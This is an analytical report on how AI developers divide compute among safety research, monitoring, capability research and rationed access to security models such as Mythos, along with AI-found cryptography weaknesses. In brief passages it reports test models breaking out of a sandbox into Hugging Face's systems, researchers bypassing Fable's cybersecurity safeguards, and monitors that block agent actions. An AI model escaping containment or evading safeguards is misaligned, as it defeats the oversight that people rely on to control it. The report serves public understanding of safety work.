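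### What Anthropic counted as safety

The 6 percent is safety's share of Anthropic's research compute. That excludes the chips used to serve customers, so safety's share of the company's total compute was smaller.

Anthropic also defined the safety category narrowly. According to IT之家, it excluded work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers (models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content). Both exclusions lower the figure, which Anthropic calls conservative. The amount of mixed work could be large. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. A rival that counted such work as safety could report a much higher share for the same research.

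News accounts disagree about a second figure, 12 percent, which EconoTimes reported as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research and IT之家 reported as safety's share within AI-driven research. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research used twice as much compute as all safety work, though the two may overlap. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of AI-driven research was twice its 6 percent share of research compute overall. AI-driven research could then have used at most half of research compute, since 12 percent of any more would exceed safety's total.

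IT之家 gives the fuller account, so its version is probably correct. If so, it also comes closest so far to answering Cotra's question of how much AI labor the companies direct to safety. About one-eighth is far more than the one worker in a thousand in her example.

A single week is a poor guide to a year, however, because the division of compute could look very different during a training run than between runs. Suppose a company uses 10 percent of its yearly research compute for the final training of its new models and does all of that training within two months. Training would take up 60 percent of the research compute during those months, leaving 40 percent for everything else, including safety.

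One week of data also cannot show whether safety's share is growing steadily, as Cotra hoped it would. The 6 percent figure does not measure unmet demand, because it would be the same whether the safety teams had received all the compute they wanted or only half. Anthropic treats these measurements as prototypes and plans to let independent evaluators track them from inside the company. It also accepts that comparisons between developers would need common methods and outside verification.

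### One pool of chips

In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, according to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. "Fungible" here means that the same chips can be used to serve customers or to run alignment experiments. Anthropic also said that demand for compute had historically exceeded its capacity and that it buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well in advance.

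Because every chip in the pool is in demand, giving the safety team more compute leaves less for another team. The pool may not be fully flexible, since Anthropic also warned investors that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. For example, a cluster built for training might be of limited use to customers but still suit safety experiments.

In an economic model of who should pay for safety compute, Gan uses Anthropic's accounts to calculate that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan estimates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent, which would lower the minimum for everything else to between 62 and 73 percent. If nearly all the compute that didn't serve customers went to research, and if the July week was typical, safety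 received roughly 4 to 5 percent of Anthropic's total compute.

The available figures for 2025 also show developers spending more on compute for research than for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, which puts the research share at about 60 percent. Epoch AI considers these numbers somewhat speculative because they come from press reports of the company's finances. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to publish their figures when they went public. Both devoted a larger share of their compute to research, with about 79 percent at MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025 and 95 percent at Z.ai in the first half.

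Most research compute goes to experiments rather than to the training runs that produce finished models. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about 10 percent of that went to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for tests of new methods, synthetic training data, basic research and models it never released. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at Z.ai, where final training took 12 percent, and at MiniMax, where it took 23 percent.

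A safety team therefore competes for compute mainly with other researchers who want to run experiments. This makes it easier to transfer compute to safety work. A company would find it hard to take a thousand chips out of a large training run halfway through, but it can postpone a few experiments without disrupting the others.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable figure for safety research in 2026. Its best-known safety figure from that year is for monitoring. In August, after models under test broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of the code-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. Constantin reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it.

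The 17 percent share calculated earlier therefore applies only if OpenAI monitors everything this way. Monitoring would use just under 2 percent of the company's compute if the system covered a tenth of what OpenAI runs, and about 9 percent if it covered half.

Monitoring also does a different job from safety research. It checks what AI agents are doing and stops or reports anything dangerous. In August 2026 one of Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents could act on them, and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system looks over finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer checking, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

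Monitoring has to continue for as long as the agents run, and doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the monitoring needed. Safety research can have more lasting benefits. If researchers discover why a model deceives its supervisors, the company can use that knowledge in every later model without repeating the research. Monitoring records may help researchers make such a discovery, but studying them still takes time and compute.

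Monitoring is also more likely to get compute than alignment research is. A company that decides its agents are too dangerous to run unmonitored must spend compute monitoring them whenever they run, so its monitoring budget grows along with its capability research. But the company can double its capability experiments without giving its alignment team more compute.

### Why better AI workers make research chips more valuable

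When AI agents make researchers more productive, a company would probably want more chips for research. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but running the tests takes chips. If AI lets a team prepare twenty experiments a week instead of five, and the team has chips for only five, most of the new ideas will wait in a queue. The team can pick the best five of the twenty, so each experiment it runs is worth more. A sixth experiment would also be worth more than before, so the company would gain more from adding the chips to run it.

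Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Progress in AI software is proportional to

*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>,

where *L* is effective research labor, from people and AI together, and *C* is research compute. If both double, progress doubles. If only labor doubles, progress rises about 1.46-fold.

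The value of one more unit of compute comes from differentiating the formula with respect to *C*, which gives

0.45 × (*L* / *C*)<sup>0.55</sup>.

Doubling labor while compute stays fixed therefore makes an extra unit of research compute 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46, times as valuable. Quadrupling labor makes it about 2.1 times as valuable, and a tenfold increase about 3.5 times. To return the value to its original level, the company would have to increase research compute by the same factor as labor.

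Suppose a chip-hour used to add as much value to a company's capability research as it could earn from a customer. After AI quadruples effective labor, the same chip-hour adds 2.1 times as much to that research. A safety team that asks for it must then persuade executives to give up 2.1 times as much capability progress. The price for an outside defender would rise by a similar factor if the company valued the progress at the same rate and charged outsiders the full opportunity cost.

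Safety researchers also get better AI workers, which makes their experiments more valuable too. If AI multiplies labor equally in both fields and the company's priorities don't change, safety's best share under the formula stays the same. But AI agents improve fastest at tasks with clear scores, and capability research has more of these than alignment research does. If AI quadrupled effective labor in capability research but only doubled it in safety, and the company still valued safety as much as before, the best ratio of safety compute to all other compute would move from 6 to 94 to 12 to 376, reducing safety's share from 6 percent to about 3 percent.

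The exponents are rough, and a company's budget gives another estimate of them if it spends on each input in proportion to what the input contributes. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and at most $2.9 billion on staff in 2025, which would make labor's exponent at most 0.41. Doubling labor would then make a unit of compute at most 1.33 times as valuable, a weaker but still considerable effect.

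### How much AI had sped up Anthropic by October 2026

Effective labor is hard to measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speedup strictly. The company would have to be indifferent between its current AI systems and a world without AI help in which every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic employees estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output about fourfold. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the speedup was fourfold in the strict sense.

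METR instead studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They examined internal data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

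The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup on well-specified tasks was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It is less clear how far this applies to messier work.

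METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although it thought other factors had mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

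Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress would require much more than twice the labor. (She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding them takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments has not sped up, labor must rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that the speedup by November had to be around tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelvefold.

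If Cotra's estimate is right, Greenblatt's formula implies that an extra unit of experiment compute was worth about three and a half times what it would have been without AI help. But her estimate assumes that Anthropic did not greatly increase its experiment compute as its researchers got faster.

### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably increased its research compute, the compute researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers have suddenly become much more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute is separate from research compute. After accounting for the added research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent.

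If AI multiplies labor by some factor and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, labor contributes 55 percent of the combined growth (measured in logarithms) and compute 45 percent. Dividing the 80 percent that METR attributed to AI in the same ratio gives 44 percent for AI itself and 36 percent for the added compute.

This reasoning assumes the company can get more chips at a constant cost. If it has to take them from customers or from large training runs, each additional chip will cost more than the last, so it will add fewer. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports Tadepalli's estimate that AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubles. The formula gives nearly the same answer. The table shows the results when effective labor quadruples.

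| How the cost of extra compute behaves | Research compute | Value of one more unit | Research progress | Labor's part of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra compute available | 1 times | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | 100% |
| Cost rises 2.5-fold per doubling | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2.6 times | about 80% |
| Cost stays constant | 4 times | 1 times | 4 times | 55% |

A safety team has reason to worry in all three cases. If extra chips are unavailable, capability researchers value the existing ones much more. If extra chips are easy to get, capability research takes four times as many, and safety's share shrinks unless its own compute grows as fast. Evidence that AI itself caused most of the acceleration would suggest stronger pressure on the price of chips, while evidence for Tadepalli's view would suggest that capability research had simply taken more of them.

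Anthropic's filing contains evidence for both sides. Its compute is a fungible pool, so the company can move chips to its researchers quickly, and a long delay in responding to better AI would be surprising. Tadepalli calculates that AI could deserve 80 percent of the credit only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment a year after the acceleration began. But about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending already went to research in 2025. Even if it had stopped serving customers, moving chips could have raised research compute by at most two-thirds, and any further increase had to come from new chips.

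Anthropic acquired many new chips. According to Gan, its compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. At that pace, research compute could have roughly quadrupled in a year without taking a larger share of the total. But research compute was also growing in the earlier period that METR used for comparison, and only faster growth than that can explain an acceleration. It is unclear from public figures whether research compute grew faster.

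There is some direct evidence that researchers wanted more compute. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". But METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding compute, which would make the same chips harder for others to get.

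The dispute also bears on whether Anthropic has met a threshold in its own safety policy. Under that policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. If Tadepalli is right about the added compute, there is less reason to think the second condition is met. But if the company added the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still indirectly caused the whole increase in the pace of progress.

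### Safety research that needs few chips

Anthropic has replied to concern about the 6 percent figure by saying that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. This is clearly true of some safety research. A researcher can work out a theory of how a model might deceive its supervisors without running large experiments, and the Claude agents described earlier tested their ideas in half-hour training runs on a single H200. If a company had equal numbers of safety and capability researchers, and each safety researcher needed a tenth as much compute as a capability researcher, safety would receive half of the labor but only about 9 percent of the compute.

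The reply is weaker for work that AI agents do. When people do the research, labor and compute are separate inputs, so a company can hire more safety researchers without finding many more chips, but AI agents need chips to run. A project that once required ten people and a small cluster might now require a small cluster for the experiments and a larger one for the agents. If safety really did receive 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research but only 6 percent of research compute overall, safety work was already relying on AI agents more heavily than other research.

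Some safety questions also concern only the largest models. For example, the Claude agents' method for supervising a stronger model did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. To find out why, researchers would have to experiment at that scale, competing for compute with the teams that train those models.

Because the safety budget is small, increasing it would slow a company's other research only slightly. Suppose Anthropic doubled safety's share of research compute from 6 to 12 percent, reducing the share for other research from 94 to 88 percent. By Greenblatt's formula, with labor unchanged, that other research would progress about 3 percent more slowly. This is a loss of roughly 11 days a year, compared with the gap of about a month that Cotra expected between the leading companies.

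## Claude Mythos Preview: rationing a security model among defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic also had to decide which outside defenders could use its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was a general-purpose model, but in testing it had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also turn many of the flaws it found into working attacks, so Anthropic did not offer it to the public.

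Instead, the company chose vetted access, in which only approved organizations may use a model. Anthropic announced the program on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 organizations would get the model first and use it to fix their own software and the open-source code that others depend on. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The program also included more than 40 other organizations that built or maintained critical software.

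Anthropic offered these organizations and later participants up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of at most about $2 million for each of the first 50. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The output price was about four times what OpenAI then charged for GPT-5.5. At Anthropic's prices, $2 million buys 80 billion input tokens or 16 billion output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations.

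### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22, when it published early results in a second *Project Glasswing* post (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

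Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that about 91 percent of the 1,752 were real flaws and 62 percent were in fact high or critical. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical.

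Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious bugs, and they had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down its reports. Part of the delay was normal, since developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. Anthropic may also have missed some patches in its count. But it concluded that people's capacity to check, report and fix flaws had become the main limit.

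More AI labor would have achieved little for these projects if spent on finding flaws, but could have achieved more if spent on fixing them. By June, many Glasswing members were also using Mythos Preview to write patches. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate program. Those without access received only the model's bug reports.

### The White House objection

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan, and an anonymous administration official then confirmed this to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

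The administration opposed the expansion because it feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's own work with the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, was already using it. The fear of misuse had some basis, because a small group from a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

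There is less evidence for the compute concern. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarizes the Journal's report. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* traces the worry about government use to a single unnamed Journal source. Anthropic denied the concern on the record, with a spokesperson saying in a statement that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more parties, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

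A rough calculation supports Anthropic. If each of the 70 newcomers had used $2 million of the model's labor, the total would have been $140 million at list prices. Judging by its third-quarter spending and recent growth, Anthropic probably spent about $7 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Even if the newcomers had used all their credits within three months and Anthropic had sold at cost, they would have accounted for about 2 percent of that spending. Officials could still have been right about peak hours, when Anthropic was already cutting its customers' quotas.

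Anthropic draws on a single pool of compute, so it could take chips from other customers or from capability research to do more work for a water company without slowing the NSA. Whether Anthropic "lacked the compute" for 70 defenders therefore depends on what else it wanted to do with its chips.

The dispute ended with a larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organizations, bringing the total to about 200. The White House does not appear to have withdrawn its objection publicly, and neither side has explained what changed. Anthropic had agreed that spring to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which would have eased any shortage of computing power. Each new organization also had to meet Anthropic's security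 requirements before getting the model.

Some of the agencies whose access the White House wanted to protect could not get the model. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. When other agencies asked in April whether they could use Mythos, the White House budget office said it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Agency technology leaders still had no clear direction on June 10, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). So 70 organizations waited about five weeks partly because the White House wanted to protect agencies' access, even though many agencies had none.

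### Risk, capacity and who was left out

A developer may ration a model to prevent misuse or because it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone. If the concern is misuse, the developer decides based on whether it trusts the applicant. Better identity checks and safeguards would let it admit more applicants, whereas more chips would not. If capacity is short, it may turn away even applicants it trusts completely, because serving one user leaves less capacity for others. More chips, higher prices or smaller quotas can solve that problem.

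Outsiders often cannot tell whether a shortage of capacity or a lack of approval is keeping them out. The difference matters to anyone saving money to buy AI labor later, because a large budget can overcome a shortage of capacity but cannot buy approval. In the Mythos case, though, officials reportedly raised both problems, and the 70 organizations could not have solved either by offering to pay more.

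Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing's 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of them. The named launch partners were all American, and the first group included few organizations from power, water or healthcare. The June group included organizations from those industries and from more than 15 countries. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was also due to get access, according to unnamed people cited in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

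Smaller firms benefited indirectly when the makers of their software fixed its flaws. Anthropic chose members partly for this reason, estimating that a major attack on most of the members that joined in June could affect more than 100 million people. But a small hospital still had to install the patches, and no Glasswing member would check software the hospital had written itself.

But the hospital could use a weaker model. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, which ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws. That is far more than the 75 serious open-source bugs patched by then, largely because these businesses were repairing their own code. Having staff who could make the changes mattered more here than access to the best model.

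### One model under two names

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two versions, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to Glasswing members. Fable's classifiers, which are separate AI systems, redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, so they also redirect some harmless requests.

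The public therefore got a Mythos-class model without most of its security skills. A programmer at a power company could ask Fable to rewrite an old billing system, but if the programmer asked for a search of the system for exploitable flaws, Opus 4.8 would probably answer instead of Fable.

Both versions cost 60 percent less than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic judged Mythos 5 comparable or somewhat stronger. A Glasswing member paying list prices could therefore get two and a half times as many tokens for the same money by waiting two months. This is the benefit that waiting is supposed to bring, but members lost access to Mythos 5 after only three days.

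On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to ensure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws.

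The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so Glasswing members could presumably go back to Mythos Preview at its higher price. On June 26 the government let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating over Glasswing's foreign members. A European utility could have lost access to Mythos 5 without notice even if it had passed every check and paid its bills.

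Limited capacity also restricted the public's use of Fable. Anthropic planned to include it in subscription plans for two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough compute to restore it to the plans. But within six weeks of the White House objection, Anthropic had offered this Mythos-class model to all its customers. That makes it harder to believe that 70 more organizations would have exceeded its capacity in April, although Fable was probably cheaper to run and Anthropic had acquired more chips.

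### Vetted access for security and biology

OpenAI chose to admit more people than Anthropic did and give them different levels of access. It introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model more willing to help vetted users with defensive tasks, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had proved their identity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

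By August, OpenAI's Daybreak program had two tiers. Most corporate security teams would get Daybreak Blue, meant for finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches. Only "trusted customer partners" could get Daybreak Red, which also covers simulating attacks and proving that a flaw is exploitable, according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*. OpenAI weighs each applicant's identity, risk and intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A small hospital might do badly on that last criterion even if OpenAI trusted it.

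OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced security work, such as linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, answered 95 percent of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The version for Blue users answered 2 percent, and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent. Approved Blue users could search for flaws but got almost no more help than the public in proving that an attacker could exploit them.

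OpenAI continued to separate general models from security models. In September it released GPT-6 Astra broadly but restricted the model's strongest security abilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On November 5 it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security agents. Anthropic moved toward a system that organizations could apply to join. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into one of them.

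Governments have negotiated better terms. OpenAI agreed to approve every verified US government body, from federal agencies to tribal governments, for Daybreak Blue at half the standard price until the end of 2028. This largely settles whether agencies can get permission to use the Blue tier. It protects them less well against scarcity, because the discounted price still rises with the standard price. If the standard price quadrupled, agencies would pay twice the original standard price.

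Anthropic set up a narrower program for biology. Fable sends most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because the skills that help design gene therapies could also help design dangerous viruses. In June, the company planned to lift these safeguards for a small number of researchers from life science organizations while keeping the cybersecurity safeguards in place. A pandemic-preparedness group left out of the program would have to use Opus 4.8 for its biology work, even though Anthropic's protein designers had found that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold.

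### How much was the head start worth?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model's skills could help attackers as well as defenders. In a draft that leaked before the launch, the company warned of models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

Suppose a model can find a flaw in a day, but the software's owner needs 60 days to write a fix and get it onto users' machines. If everyone receives the model at once, attackers can exploit the flaw for up to 60 days. If the owner receives the model 60 days early, the flaw may be fixed before attackers can exploit it. Defenders without early access are no worse off as long as attackers also lack the model, and they benefit whenever a vendor fixes software they use. They are worse off if attackers get an equally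 good model before them, perhaps by stealing access or using a rival's product.

Fable was released 63 days after Glasswing was announced. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and finders customarily wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, so that users have time to install it. Together these steps take about 59 days, which leaves about four to find, check and report a flaw. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so including the slower ones would raise it.

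Many defenders had much less time than that.

| Defenders | Earliest access | Lead over the June 9 release |
|---|---|---|
| Many launch partners | several weeks before April 7 | more than 63 days |
| Other initial members | about April 7 | about 63 days |
| The 70 proposed in April | about April 29, if the White House had agreed | about 41 days |
| The 150 added in June | June 2 | 7 days at most |

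However, Fable's safeguards blocked most of the dangerous security skills, so the head start did not really end on June 9. A rival model without such safeguards was more likely to end it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. By October, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so they may have been about as good as Mythos Preview was in April. By that estimate, the first members had a head start of about six months and the June group had about four.

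Companies like Mozilla that can repair their own code can fix many flaws in six months, so early access was probably better for them than a release to everyone in April. The case for early access is weaker for open-source projects, whose maintainers could not keep up with the reports they already had. The benefit of making other defenders wait also shrinks as open-weight models improve, because attackers can download those models without approval, while a hospital that wants a better one still has to apply.

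## Cryptography research with models that outsiders cannot use

Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview on their own software, but outsiders cannot use a model that its developer keeps for internal use. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that such models had found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects internet traffic. Outside cryptographers had to rely on what the companies and the US government chose to tell them.

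### The gap between the internal model and the one on sale

Some gap between internal and public access is unavoidable, because a developer has to test a model before selling it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview at least ten weeks before the public got a model of the same class.

The same delay matters more when models improve faster. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a developer with a ten-week lead over its customers can give its internal model tasks about 1.5 times as long as their models can complete. If it doubles every two months, a ten-week lead allows tasks about 2.2 times as long. A company could therefore keep its usual release schedule throughout the critical period and still pull further ahead of its customers.

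A leader might also deliberately lengthen the delay to save chips for its own research or to stop rivals from training their models on its model's answers, though this would hurt it if competition were close. Dangerous skills in a model add to the delay because the developer has to build safeguards first.

The government can also hold a model back. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He does not name the models or give the reasons.

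### What the unreleased models found

Computers use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys over an open network and to check digital signatures. Most of the systems in use, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one that large, but NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The security of the two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depends on how hard it is to find certain points in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

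On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three strengthen confidence in a slower alternative.

The attack matters mostly in theory. The number of operations it needs grows roughly like *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, where *n* is the size of each structured block. Leaving out constants and using base-2 logarithms, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies that number by 2<sup>17</sup>, compared with 2<sup>256</sup> for an attack that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> operations. But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding blocks. At the sizes people use, the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum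 operations, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make it practical.

Anthropic also said it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considered this and the three supporting papers meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems are secure.

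The more alarming discoveries stayed private. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected systems, but Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume they included "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). According to VandeHei, the developers had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

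In their own announcement on December 2, US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). But the NSA told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

### Who could check the work

Anthropic sent drafts of the lattice papers to several outside cryptographers and to the US government on November 16, two weeks before publication. Outside cryptographers worked out how far the attack was from being practical, and used AI models to optimize it and estimate the resources it would need. People had to do this work even though computers had checked the proofs. As Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, a verified proof does not settle what a result means for security.

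These reviewers could not direct the model that had found the results. NIST has chosen a backup standard called HQC, which uses different mathematics. A cryptographer who wanted to know whether HQC would withstand the same kind of analysis could ask Anthropic to try it, but could not run the model on HQC or decide how long to run it.

Engineers have good reason to trust a system more if a very capable model spends a month attacking it and gets nowhere, but they learn almost nothing if the model spends only an afternoon. CIRG therefore urged developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each. Even if developers shared all of this, it would cover only the systems they had chosen to test.

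Outsiders could not check the private findings because Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted access to them and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Meanwhile, rumors spread. Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that much of the early alarm seems to have come from people misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that developers were sitting on "bombshells".

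The models that outsiders can use may also become less helpful for this work. Both companies are adding safeguards so that their commercial and internal models will not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But someone who tests a system to protect it has to look for the same attacks as someone who wants to break it. As worded, the safeguards would still let a cryptographer test a new design that nobody uses yet, but testing the systems that banks and hospitals already depend on would be harder. Vetted access could solve this, as it partly did for software flaws, but the companies did not offer it in their statement.

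### The reported pause

The New York Times reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to Digg's summary of the article, the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it.

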